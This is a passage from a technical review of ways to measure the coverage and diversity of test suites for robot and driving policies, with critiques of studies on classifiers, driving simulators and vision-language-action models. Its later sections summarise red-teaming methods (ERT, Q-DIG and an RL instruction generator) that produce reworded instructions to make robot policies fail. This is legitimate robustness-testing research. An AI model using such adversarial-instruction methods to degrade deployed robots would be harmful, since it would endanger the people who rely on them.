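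The suites would need to be small enough for their coverage to differ. If the researcher cut the table into quarters, the map would have 36 cells. A suite of 100 random trials would cover about 94% of them, so most suites of that size would have nearly the same coverage. A suite of 20 would cover about 43%, which leaves more room for suites to differ.

Researchers could also use the map to test whether distance from the training data predicts the policy's performance, because the demonstrations covered only two quarters of the table, two of the three heights and two of the three camera positions. One result already suggests that distance alone is not enough to predict it, since the policy did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, despite having the same number of demonstrations for both.

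Counting failure modes would be harder. The trials are scored by how far the robot got, which for the block task ranges from no progress through touching the block to grasping it. But a robot can fail to grasp a block for several reasons, and the scores don't distinguish them. Each combination also ran only once. Liao and colleagues treat the policy's randomness as negligible because repeated trials looked consistent, but they also mention it as a possible reason why their prediction error never reached zero. Near the edge of a failing region, a second trial might have had a different result.

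### How far the results carry over

A planted fault has one cause, and the tester can switch it off to see which accidents disappear. Failures of a learned policy come from its training data and weights, and there is usually no single line of code or threshold to restore. These failures may also depend on combinations of factors more often than the York faults did. If so, the York experiments would understate the value of coverage.

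A closer imitation would be to plant the weakness in the training data, as Qi and colleagues did when they trained policies on objects whose colour always matched their type. The tester would then know which combinations the policy had never seen and could check which suites exposed the weakness. The choice of weakness would still influence the result, because a weakness involving two factors favours pairwise coverage.

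Complete maps avoid that choice, but each added factor multiplies the running time. A fourth factor with 25 values would have extended the parking runs from 43 hours to about 45 days, and three levels of lighting would have tripled the robot arm's 39 hours. Sorokin and colleagues expect difficulties beyond about three factors. They recommend CID for evaluating algorithms during development, not for judging the tests of a finished product.

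A map also describes only one version of a policy. Liao and colleagues collected extra demonstrations for the cup and pot tasks, retrained the policies and repeated the trials for parts of the map. The new policies scored the same or better on most combinations, but worse on a few.

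## Studies that correlate suite scores with faults found

A correlation study takes less preparation than planting faults or mapping a whole situation space, because it needs only a large pool of tests with known results. The researcher draws many suites from the pool, computes a diversity or coverage score for each, counts the distinct faults each suite reveals, and checks whether suites with higher scores reveal more. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this for Java programs, and others have since done it for image classifiers and simulated cars.

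### Why the suites must have the same size

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the suites by score with their order by number of faults. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of suites and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of suite i. The result is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

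Suppose a researcher draws four suites of 10 scenes and four of 40.

| Suite | Scenes | Cells covered | Faults revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 | 40 | 21 | 8 |
| 7 | 40 | 22 | 5 |
| 8 | 40 | 23 | 7 |

Among the four small suites, the ranks for coverage and faults found differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 10, so ρ is 0, and the same is true of the four large suites. For all eight suites together, the squares add up to 20 and ρ is 0.76. The pooled correlation is strong because the large suites cover more cells and find more faults, but coverage doesn't help in choosing between two suites of the same size.

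Random suites in the sixteen-cell example behave similarly, except that coverage correlates weakly with failure modes reached even among suites of the same size. The Pearson correlation between cells visited and failure modes reached is 0.21 among suites of five scenes and 0.18 among suites of twenty. In an equal mixture of the two sizes, it rises to 0.59.

The fixed size also has to be small enough for both the score and the number of faults to vary. A saturated score, like VLATest's position coverage at 1,000 scenes, can't correlate with the number of faults.

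### Counting the faults of an image classifier

Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran their correlation study on six pairs of network and dataset. The images showed handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects or house numbers. For each pair they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

The researchers counted groups of similar mistakes as faults, instead of counting every misclassified image. They described each misclassified image with 512 features from VGG-16, a pretrained image network, along with the correct class and the class that the tested network had chosen. A program then compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions and looked for dense clusters. The researchers counted each cluster as one fault and left out images outside any cluster. This gave between 85 and 187 faults per pair.

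To check whether the failures in a cluster share a cause, they retrained two of the networks on their original training images plus 85% of one cluster. The original networks had misclassified every image in the clusters. After retraining, accuracy on the remaining 15% of the same cluster averaged 67% for one network and 69% for the other, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters. The clusters therefore separate causes to some extent, but the improvement on other clusters suggests that many faults overlap. Only the ten largest clusters were big enough for this check.

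A developer could run the same check on a robot policy by adding demonstrations for one presumed failure mode and testing whether the policy also improves on the others.

### Diversity scores against neuron coverage

Before looking at faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether each diversity score rises when a set of 100 images includes more classes. Geometric diversity, the volume-based score, rose steadily, and standard deviation mostly rose. They dropped a third score, based on how well a file-compression program shrinks the set, because it barely changed and took about an hour per set to compute.

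They compared the remaining two scores with seven kinds of neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs a number depending on the image. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one image in the suite. It is modeled on code coverage, with neurons in place of lines of code. The table gives the number of settings, out of 30, in which each measure had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

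| Measure | What raises the score | Significant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Image features that span a larger volume | 30 |
| Standard deviation | Features farther from their average | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | Reaching more parts of each neuron's usual output range | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | More neurons that rank among the three most active in their layer | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | A wider range of how improbable the activations are, given the training data | 3 |
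| Neuron coverage | More neurons above the threshold | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | More outputs above or below the usual range | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | More outputs above the usual range | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise | A wider range of distances from the training activations | 0 |

Across the seven coverage criteria, the correlation with faults found was significant in 18 of 210 settings. If no criterion were related to faults, chance would produce about five. But all seven were measured on the same suites, so the 18 results are not independent, and some correlations were significantly negative. For one digit network, strong activation coverage had a correlation with faults of −0.29 in suites of 200 images and 0.32 in suites of 1,000.

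Neuron coverage has a weaker rationale than code coverage. A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, but an active neuron is only a small part of a computation spread over the whole network. A few images are usually enough to activate most neurons. Much of the early support for neuron coverage also came from adversarial images, which researchers had altered to fool the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which coverage correlated with errors on such images but not on natural ones. Testers also need access to the network's internals to measure neuron coverage, which they often lack for commercial policies.

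### How much weight the geometric-diversity result can bear

Geometric diversity was clearly the best of the nine measures, but its correlations were modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for everyday objects, house numbers and one of the two digit networks. If scores and fault counts are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 means the higher-scoring of two random suites reveals more faults about 60% of the time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected moderate values because the clusters only approximate the faults.

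The results are also surprisingly uniform. With 60 suites, a correlation of 0.3 varies by chance by about 0.12 from one experiment to the next, so about a third of the 30 settings should have missed significance, but none did. The experiment is worth repeating with more suites before relying on the exact figures.

The correlation may also be partly circular, because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and the fault clusters. A suite that is spread out in these features might touch more clusters even if the clusters were unrelated to the causes of the faults. To test this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set, including correctly classified images, and counted how many of these general clusters each suite covered. The count had no significant positive correlation with faults in any of eight settings. This weakens the objection, though a count of clusters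 is a cruder measure of spread than a volume.

The result depends on grouping the misclassified images. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the raw number of misclassified images, so a developer who judged diversity by the failure rate would have seen no benefit from diversity.

A correlation among random suites also doesn't show what happens when a generator maximises the score. Random suites of the same size have fairly similar scores, whereas a generator can reach much higher ones, perhaps by adding strange backgrounds or visual noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did not use their scores to select or generate tests. Finding out what happens would require comparing generators with the same test budget.

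### Areas on a map of driving scenarios

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, studied whole driving scenarios instead of single images. They used 28,964 scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. A failure was a collision or an unsafe distance to something else for Apollo, and leaving the lane for the lane-keeping system.

To compute the test suite instance space adequacy (TISA) scores, a program first selects the features that best predict whether the car fails, such as its speed or the number of right turns. It then plots each scenario as a point on a two-dimensional map instead of assigning it to a cell. The map is arranged so that the features and the outcome change steadily from one side to the other. The scores are areas on this map. These are the correlations between the scores and the number of failing scenarios.

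| Measure | Definition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing area | Area where failures outnumber passes | Very high, significant in both datasets |
| Total area | Area that all scenarios occupy | Very low |
| Coverage | Total area as a share of the area that the feature ranges allow | Moderate, not significant |
| Euclidean distance | Differences in feature values between scenarios | Moderate to high, not always significant |
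| Shannon index | Variety and evenness of feature values | Strongly positive in one dataset, negative in the other |

Neelofar and Aleti also tried standard deviation and the compression-based score, and found no significant correlation for either.

The failing area is an outcome measure, so a high correlation is not surprising, and the sampling method makes one almost inevitable. Neelofar and Aleti used 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios each, which rules out an effect of suite size, but they fixed the share of failures in each sample in advance, in steps from 5% to 75%. In a part of the map where 80% of the Apollo scenarios normally fail, only about 21% would fail in a sample with 5% failures overall, so this part would not count as failing area. In a sample with 75% failures, even a part with a normal failure rate of 30% would have about 61% failures and would count. The failing area therefore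 grows with the number of failures the researchers put into the sample.

The method also complicates the diversity results. The samples mix a failing and a passing pool in different proportions, so a diversity score can rise with the share of failing scenarios just because the failing pool is more varied. This may be why the Shannon index's correlation with faults changed sign between the datasets. The study also counts every failing scenario as a separate fault, so a thousand versions of one collision count as a thousand faults.

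The measures that would help a developer plan tests did poorly. Total area hardly correlated with failures. The denominator for coverage depends on the map's outer boundary, which comes from the highest and lowest feature values in the suite itself, so a suite with a narrow range of speeds is compared with a narrow range of possibilities. Neelofar and Aleti suggest fixed limits based on the conditions in which the car is supposed to operate.

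They left out geometric diversity because it needs many features. It would also be unsuitable for a large robot suite described by only ten factors.

### Cells based on what the car senses

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) ignores everything outside the region that a car can physically reach, because a parked van 200 metres away, for example, makes no difference to a car that can stop within 30. It computes the reachable region from the car's current state and dynamics, combines it with the sensor readings, and approximates the relevant surroundings with a simple geometric shape. Each distinct shape is in effect a cell. A finer approximation separates more situations but takes more computation.

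A faster car can reach a larger region, so the same street may count as a different situation at a different speed. Coverage of listed factors would reflect this difference only if the tester had listed speed as a factor.

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested two vehicles in two simulators and report a "high-positive correlation" between PhysCov and the number of crashes found. This result is more relevant to robots than the classifier result, because the vehicles move and react. It is also harder to interpret, because the correlation supports the choice of cells only to the extent that the suites were the same size, and many of the crashes may share one cause.

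*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) turns each sensor input into a scene graph, a network of the objects in view connected by spatial relations, such as one car being to the left of another. Inputs with the same abstracted graph fall into the same coverage class. Developers can understand these classes more easily than distances between embeddings, and can use them to check whether the dataset contains a required situation.

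Woodlief and colleagues' main result is that S3C distinguished classes of failure-causing inputs better than existing techniques. This result concerns the classes and is not a correlation across suites. It bears on the uniformity assumption behind running only one test per class. But a method could separate failures perfectly by giving every image its own class, and coverage would then be the number of different images. A good set of classes therefore has to group many inputs together as well as separate failures.

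Later work has tried to make such measures easier to apply. *SCOUT* (2025) points out that measures like PhysCov often depend on simulator-specific abstractions or an explicit model of the environment. Its method labels coverage with a large vision-language model, then trains a small network to predict those labels from sensor features. This reduces the computation needed for scoring, but the small network can reproduce mistakes in the labels. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) continues the graph-based work, and its literature review still describes coverage analysis as an open challenge.

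### Sequences of manoeuvres and a contrary case

Jin and Rajan (2026), in *Maneuver Sequence Coverage of Scenarios for Autonomous Driving System*, argue that many driving failures come from a sequence of manoeuvres rather than a single one. Braking and then changing lane can be dangerous when the reverse order is not, but a measure that only records which manoeuvres occurred treats the two orders as the same. Jin and Rajan therefore count sequences of manoeuvres. On a large set of scenarios, coverage of four-step sequences detected 100% of violations and threats, compared with 35% for four-way combinatorial coverage and about 30% for an earlier metric, ComOpt.

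These detection rates don't show whether suites with higher sequence coverage find more faults at a fixed size. Sequence coverage may simply require more tests, since ten manoeuvres form 210 unordered groups of four but 5,040 ordered sequences of four. A fair comparison would use the same number of scenarios for each criterion.

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) reports that coverage fell as the tests became more useful in one driving simulation. The simulation placed one to five pedestrians beside a straight road. Some crossed at random, some crossed when the car came close, and others used learning or planning to produce difficult encounters. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Each setup ran five times, with 100 tests per run.

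When there were few pedestrians, more capable pedestrians produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations. Coverage was lower because the simulator stopped each test as soon as it became interesting, so the car had less time to encounter other situations. Franco-Vivo did not count the car's passes or failures, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about faults.

The same effect could easily occur with robot policies. If rollouts end when the robot drops an object, a suite with many drops has short rollouts and may visit fewer states. A coverage score computed from the run would then penalise the suite for finding failures. Testers could reduce the problem by scoring the same number of steps from every rollout, though they would miss anything that happens later.

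### What may carry over to manipulation

None of these studies used a robot arm, but researchers could repeat the design with recorded rollouts. They would first have to sort the failures into failure modes. They would also need about 120 suites of each size to detect a correlation of 0.3 nine times in ten, twice as many as in the classifier experiments. If the pool of rollouts were small, many suites would share the same rollouts, and the effective number of suites would be lower.

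The idea behind PhysCov should transfer fairly well to VLAs. A policy that predicts one second of motion at a time can't touch a bottle at the far end of the table during that second, so a coverage measure could count only the space around the gripper and ignore the bottle until the gripper comes near it. This would stop distant distractors from raising the score, but it could also miss failures, because a VLA may react to anything in the image. For example, the policy may reach by mistake for a distant red cup, even though the cup is too far away to obstruct the arm.

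Scene graphs are easy to obtain in simulation, and RoboLab's language model already describes scenes through spatial relations. A graph can distinguish a cup on a plate from a cup beside the plate, but a shift of two centimetres usually leaves every relation unchanged. Testers would have to add distances or contact points to the graph to capture such shifts.

Contact is a larger difference between the two fields. In a driving test, contact usually counts as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch objects to do its job. Whether a grasp holds depends on friction, weight and stiffness, which a camera may not reveal. A full and an empty metal bottle look alike, so any image-based measure would put them in the same cell, even though the robot might drop only the full one.

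Scores based on the first image can miss differences between rollouts of long tasks. An image classifier makes one decision per image, but a policy's actions change what it sees next. Two rollouts can begin in nearly identical scenes and diverge after a slightly different grasp. To capture such differences, testers could count manoeuvre sequences, such as grasping, dropping and grasping again. Some of the failures on the SO-101 arm, such as carrying on after a missed grasp, can only be described as sequences. This approach would require a program that reliably divides the motion into steps, and the score would only be available after the rollouts.

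The driving measures also don't account for written instructions. A table with a blue star and a red cup gives the same scene graph and the same reachable space whether the robot is told to pick up the star or the cup. The policy may succeed at one and fail at the other, so a cell for a VLA has to include the instruction as well as the scene.

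## Equal-budget comparisons of test generators on robot policies

In an equal-budget comparison, researchers give several generators the same number of rollouts on the same policy and compare the failures each one finds. This can show what happens when a generator is built to raise its diversity score, which a correlation among random suites can't. Several groups have run such comparisons on VLAs, varying either the scene or the instruction.

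### Distance and learned prediction on a pick-up task

Kanwal and colleagues compared six generators on four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1. They used a single simulated task, picking up an object, because VLAs had done best on it in earlier studies and failures would be harder to find. Each test places one of seven objects, such as a carrot, a spoon or a Red Bull can, within a 45 by 40 centimetre area. They ran 200 tests per policy with each generator and repeated this ten times.

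The random generator runs whatever scene it draws, and the distance-only generator always runs the candidate farthest from the earlier tests, as FATE-VLA does at first. The other four are versions of FATE-VLA and add its failure classifier. In two of them the classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 150 decision trees. The "sorted forest" ranks the candidates by distance and runs the most distant one that the forest predicts will fail. The "weighted forest" runs the candidate with the highest value of

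α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the rescaled distance from the nearest earlier test. The weight α rises from almost 0 to 0.85 by the 170th test, so distance counts most at first and predicted failure later. These are the failure rates.

| Policy | Random | Distance only | Sorted forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
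| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Using distance alone raised the failure rate by about one percentage point, while using learned prediction nearly doubled the rate for GR00T-N1.6. OpenVLA failed almost every test, so no generator could find many more failures than random generation.

The small effect of distance is expected, because if 36% of the situation space fails, random tests and tests spread evenly over the space will both fail about 36% of the time. Software testers use distance-based sampling to find the first failure sooner, which helps when failures are rare and clustered. With GR00T-N1.6, random sampling finds its first failure in fewer than three tests on average, so distance-based sampling can save very few tests. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of diversity, and any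 benefit from spreading tests out would have to appear in how much the failures differ.

### Why coverage under failure rises with the number of failures

Kanwal and colleagues measured trajectory coverage, which counts the regions of the table that the target object occupies. They also computed the same score for failing rollouts only ("under failure") and the share of the seven objects that had at least one failure. The scores for GR00T-N1.6 were as follows.

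| Score | Random | Distance only | Sorted forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory coverage | about 86% | about 86% | about 86% | about 86% |
| Trajectory coverage under failure | 78.2% | 79.9% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Failed-object coverage | 95.7% | 95.8% | 84.8% | 97.1% |

All four generators had the same trajectory coverage, although a typical random suite contained about 71 failures and a typical sorted-forest suite about 131. That coverage is close to the 87% that 200 random placements would reach on a grid of 100 equal cells, like the one implied by VLATest's results.

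Coverage under failure was higher for the guided generators, but it tends to rise with the number of failures even if their positions are random, because an extra failure can never lower it. If failures fell at random into 100 equally likely regions, expected coverage would be 51% for 71 failures and 73% for 131. The reported scores are higher, and 71 failures could not fill 78 of 100 regions if each counted once. Kanwal and colleagues must have used fewer regions for this score or counted several positions per rollout, perhaps because the robot pushed the object around. In either case, the score would still tend to favor generators that find more failures.

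A fairer comparison would draw 71 of the sorted forest's failures at random and count the positions they cover, a method ecologists call rarefaction. There was also little room for improvement, because failures can only cover positions that were tested, and the random generator was already within 8 points of that limit.

Because of this bias, a fall in the score is better evidence than a rise. One of the six generators used distance and a single decision tree instead of a forest. On π0, its failure rate was 68.8%, compared with 54.0% for the random generator, but its coverage under failure was lower, at 68.6% compared with 72.1%. It found more failures at fewer positions, so it must have concentrated on part of the table.

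The sorted forest concentrated on certain objects instead. Each generator had 70 chances to find a failing object, one for each of seven objects in each of ten runs. On GR00T-N1.6, the random generator missed 3 and the weighted forest missed 2, a difference of one object in one run. The sorted forest missed about 11, although it found the most failures. The paper calls its scores medians, but a median of ten such runs couldn't be 95.7%, so these counts treat the scores as averages. The sorted forest's classifier had presumably learned which objects the policy handles worst, and the generator kept choosing them.

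Kanwal and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that learned prediction finds more failures per rollout. It is weak evidence for their conclusion that their generators reveal more diverse failure modes, because object and position describe the circumstances of a failure, and the researchers did not sort the failures by behaviour or cause.

### Quality-diversity archives and their score

MAP-Elites belongs to a family of algorithms called quality-diversity search. Their grid of stored scenes is called an archive, and here each cell keeps the scene with the highest failure rate found so far. The score of the archive is the sum of these rates:

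Σ max P(x)

The sum runs over the cells, the maximum runs over the scenes x in each cell, and P(x) is the policy's failure rate in scene x. A second scene in the same cell raises the score only if the policy fails more often in it than in the first, so a generator can't raise the score by repeating one failure. Adding a scene never lowers the score, just as it never lowers the number of failures found.

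In the sixteen-cell example, suppose the descriptors are object position and light. The archive then has four cells, and every scene has a failure rate of 0 or 1. Suite B, the only one that reaches both failure modes, scores 3, while A scores 2 and C scores 1. If the descriptors are camera and distractor instead, A and B tie at 2, and C scores 1. C's repetition lowers its score in both cases, but whether B ranks above A depends on the descriptors. The score also doesn't measure how many failure modes a suite reaches, since A scores 2 with M1 alone.

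### Descriptors taken from the policy

Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, takes its descriptors from the policy itself. At the start of each rollout, they record the activations in the last layer before the policy computes its actions, and call this vector a policy embedding. If the tablecloth doesn't affect the policy's actions, a new tablecloth should hardly change the embedding, even though it changes the image a lot. A small shift of the cup should change the embedding if the shift affects the policy's next movement.

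Each vector has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, far too many for a grid. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep only the first two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings of a sample of scenes vary most. They divide the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells.

These two components account for about half of the variance. Two scenes that differ only in the discarded directions end up in the same cell, even if the policy fails in them for different reasons. The directions with the most variation may also have little to do with failure, and might mainly reflect camera movement, for example. The embeddings describe the first moment of a rollout, so they can't distinguish failures that begin the same way and diverge after contact.

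Q-DEG varies 25 numbers per scene, which set the object positions, the camera pose, the light position and two colours. If the changed scene no longer matches the instruction, for example because "the bowl next to the plate" has moved away from the plate, a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to restore the match. The policy then runs four times in the scene.

The search uses CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards scenes with high rewards. In Q-DEG, a scene's reward is its failure rate minus its cell's threshold. The threshold starts at 0. Whenever a scene in the cell has a failure rate above the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that rate. A scene with a failure rate of 75% gets a reward of 0.75 if its cell is empty. After ten such scenes in the same cell, the threshold is about 0.49 and the next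 one gets only 0.26, so the search gradually moves to other cells. Repaired scenes get a lower reward, depending on how far the repair moved them.

### Q-DEG against random and failure-only search

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler generators on π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten pick-and-place tasks. The randomised generator draws scenes close to the default layout. Failure-only search uses CMA-ES with the failure rate as its reward and no archive. Each generator had a budget of 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes with four rollouts each, and the researchers ran the comparison three times.

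Zhao and colleagues counted the mixed scenes, in which the policy both failed and succeeded at least once. A single success proves that a scene is solvable. Failure-only search found about as many mixed scenes as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few layouts. Q-DEG found more mixed scenes on π0.5, which was harder to make fail. They attribute this to unusual scenes in the archive that serve as starting points for further search. The randomised scenes caused few failures in the two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

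Q-DEG's scenes also had a higher average DINOv2 distance than those of either simpler generator on all three policies. This check is partly independent because Q-DEG diversified the policy embeddings, not the images. But Q-DEG also varies the camera pose and table colour, which can change an image without creating a new kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues did not sort the failures into modes, so neither the distance nor the number of mixed scenes shows how many modes Q-DEG reached.

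### Varied scenes that the policy never solves

Zhao and colleagues also tried a generator that draws every number uniformly from its whole valid range. It produced varied scenes, but in most of them the policies failed every time. The 3,200 rollouts yielded an average of 0 mixed scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. The average DINOv2 distance among the mixed scenes was 0.255 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.291 for π0.5. A suite that maximised visual diversity alone could easily consist of scenes like these, where almost every test fails and the developer can't tell a weak policy from an impossible task.

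However, the rule about mixed scenes can exclude failures in solvable scenes. The uniform generator used the same ranges for all three policies, and π0.5 succeeded at least once in each of 179 mixed scenes. Many scenes drawn from these ranges are therefore solvable, yet π0-FAST produced no mixed scenes. Q-DEG sets the failure rate to 0 whenever all four rollouts fail, so none of π0-FAST's failures in these scenes would count toward the Q-DEG score. Q-DEG would also give 0 to all three suites in the sixteen-cell example, where the policy either always fails or always succeeds.

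The rule is also imprecise with only four rollouts. A scene in which the policy fails 95% of the time has a 19% chance of counting as mixed, as does one in which it fails 5% of the time. The rule makes sense for Q-DEG, which needs successful rollouts as training data. But a tester who wants a list of failure modes should keep the scenes that always fail and check by other means whether they are solvable.

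### Retraining as a test of value

If a generator's scenes expose real weaknesses, training on them should help the policy in other scenes too. Zhao and colleagues took the shortest successful rollout from each mixed scene, added 10% of the original training data and retrained the policy. They reserved 20% of each generator's scenes for testing. The table gives the average success rate over four test sets: the default tasks and the reserved scenes of the three generators.

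| Source of the extra training scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Randomised | 49.4% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Failure-only search | 45.5% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Q-DEG | 56.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG has the highest average success rate for every policy, but each generator's average includes reserved scenes from that same generator, which favours it. On π0.5, Q-DEG's 1.7-point lead over failure-only search depends on including these scenes. The policy trained on Q-DEG scenes succeeded in 81.8% of rollouts on reserved Q-DEG scenes but only 58.0% on the failure-only scenes. The policy trained on failure-only scenes succeeded in about 70% on both.

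The default tasks and the randomised scenes favour neither Q-DEG nor failure-only search. Averaged over these two sets, Q-DEG leads by 9.0 points for π0-FAST, 8.2 for OpenVLA-OFT and 3.4 for π0.5, so the test sets alone do not explain its advantage.

The amount of training data is another confounder, because each mixed scene contributes one rollout and Q-DEG found more mixed scenes on π0.5. On OpenVLA-OFT, the two searches found similar numbers of mixed scenes, so the gap between success rates of 79.2% and 64.8% is better evidence that diversity helps. But those scenes may also differ in difficulty. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to train on equal numbers of scenes with the same failure rates. Repeated training runs would also help, since Zhao and colleagues report these success rates without error margins.

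Another hint is that π0.5 averaged 75.7% over the same four test sets after training on the uniform generator's scenes, 7 points more than after training on the randomised scenes. Zhao and colleagues call the two only comparable. The scores are nearly equal on the randomised test set, but the policy trained on uniform scenes scored 8 to 11 points higher on the other three.

Retraining measures how useful scenes are as training data, which can differ from how many failure modes they reveal. A failure mode in which the policy never succeeds contributes no training examples, however important it is. The next section covers Zhao and colleagues' tests of the retrained π0.5 on a physical arm.

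### Diversity scores for instructions

Other generators leave the scene alone and reword the instruction. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), the 2024 method of Karnik and colleagues, shows a vision-language model an image of the scene and asks for difficult instructions for a given task. It tests them on the robot and puts those that failed into the next request as examples. In each round it generates five sets of instructions and keeps the most diverse by CLIP embeddings. (The formula printed for this diversity is an average similarity, so maximising it literally would select the least diverse set. This is presumably a slip.)

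Karnik and colleagues compared ERT with a language model that only rephrased the original instructions. On the CALVIN benchmark, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded about 90% of the time with the original instructions, 67% with the rephrased ones and 53% with ERT's. On the RLBench benchmark, the policy's success fell from 79% to 3% with ERT's instructions. ERT's instructions also had the highest BLEU diversity.

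ERT's extra failures could come from the variety of its instructions, but unfamiliar wording alone could also explain them. The rephrasing model saw the original instructions and ERT did not, and Karnik and colleagues suspect that seeing them kept the rephrased instructions close to the policy's training data.

A later comparison found the opposite relation between BLEU diversity and failure. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DIG, a quality-diversity search over instructions. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless step-by-step detail. In each cell, Q-DIG keeps the instruction with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. This value is greatest when p is 50%, so the search favours instructions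 the policy sometimes follows over those it never follows.

Srikanth and colleagues ran ERT and Q-DIG for the same number of rounds with the same number of instructions per round. The table gives results on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that all start from the same scene. The diversity and coverage values are for OpenVLA-OFT. The success rates come from testing policies, before any retraining, on two instructions per task from each generator.

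| Instructions | BLEU diversity | Styles covered | OpenVLA-OFT success | π0.5 success | GR00T N1.6 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Rephrased | 0.963 | 36% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 0.951 | 33% | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 0.947 | 97% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the generator with the highest BLEU diversity caused the fewest failures. The differences in BLEU diversity are small, but this result doesn't support the idea that higher diversity goes with more failures.

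Style coverage did not predict failure rates either. ERT covered a third of the styles and Q-DIG nearly all of them, but OpenVLA-OFT failed about equally often on both sets of instructions. The coverage comparison also favors Q-DIG, which targets these eight styles, while the other two generators do not use them. A language model assigns each instruction to a style, and Q-DIG uses the same model's assignments during its search to decide which instructions to keep. Its high coverage confirms that it works as designed, but a fair comparison of the generators would need an independent list of styles. Styles also describe only the input, so two different styles could cause the same kind of failure.

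Retraining policies on generated instructions gives no consistent ranking of the generators. Srikanth and colleagues retrained each policy on eight instructions per task from one generator, then tested it on the original instructions and two new ones from each generator. These are the average success rates.

| Source of the extra training instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
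| None | 76.9% | 76.8% | 33.9% |
| Rephrased | 55.8% | 82.6% | 42.5% |
| ERT | 87.3% | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Q-DIG | 82.1% | 82.3% | 49.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, ERT's instructions helped OpenVLA-OFT most, Q-DIG's helped GR00T N1.6 most, and the source made no difference to π0.5. Rephrased instructions made OpenVLA-OFT much worse there, but in a different simulator, SimplerEnv, they helped the same type of policy more than the other two sets did, raising its success rate from 37.0% to 60.5%. The set with the highest style coverage was the best choice for only one of the three policies on LIBERO-Goal.

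*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an instruction generator by reinforcement learning. A generator rewarded for each failure tends to collapse onto a few repetitive instructions that reliably cause failure. To avoid this, the method derives its instructions from evaluating a uniform policy, which gives every option the same probability. Average success across π0 and OpenVLA fell from 93.33% to 5.85%. Tong and colleagues report that their method found more varied and more effective instructions than earlier methods did. The drop in success measures only effectiveness, since a single instruction that always caused failure could produce a similar drop.

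### Whether a suite stays useful for other policies

All these generators adapt their tests to one policy, so the tests may be less useful for its next version. Karnik and colleagues found some transfer between policies, as instructions that ERT had refined on 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success of GR-1, which has a different design. They did not check whether more diverse sets transferred better.

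Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer more directly, though on simplified versions of four Atari games (Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders) instead of robots. For each game, they trained more than 100 policies and selected two separate groups of strong ones, one to help choose the tests and the other to evaluate them. Each test starts the policy from a given game state, and the policy fails if the game ends within ten steps.

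The difficulty of a test is the share of the selection policies that fail it, but a test that all of them fail scores 0. This rule resembles Q-DEG's, except that a success by any policy in the group shows that a test is solvable, so a weak policy that always fails doesn't remove its own failures from the suite.

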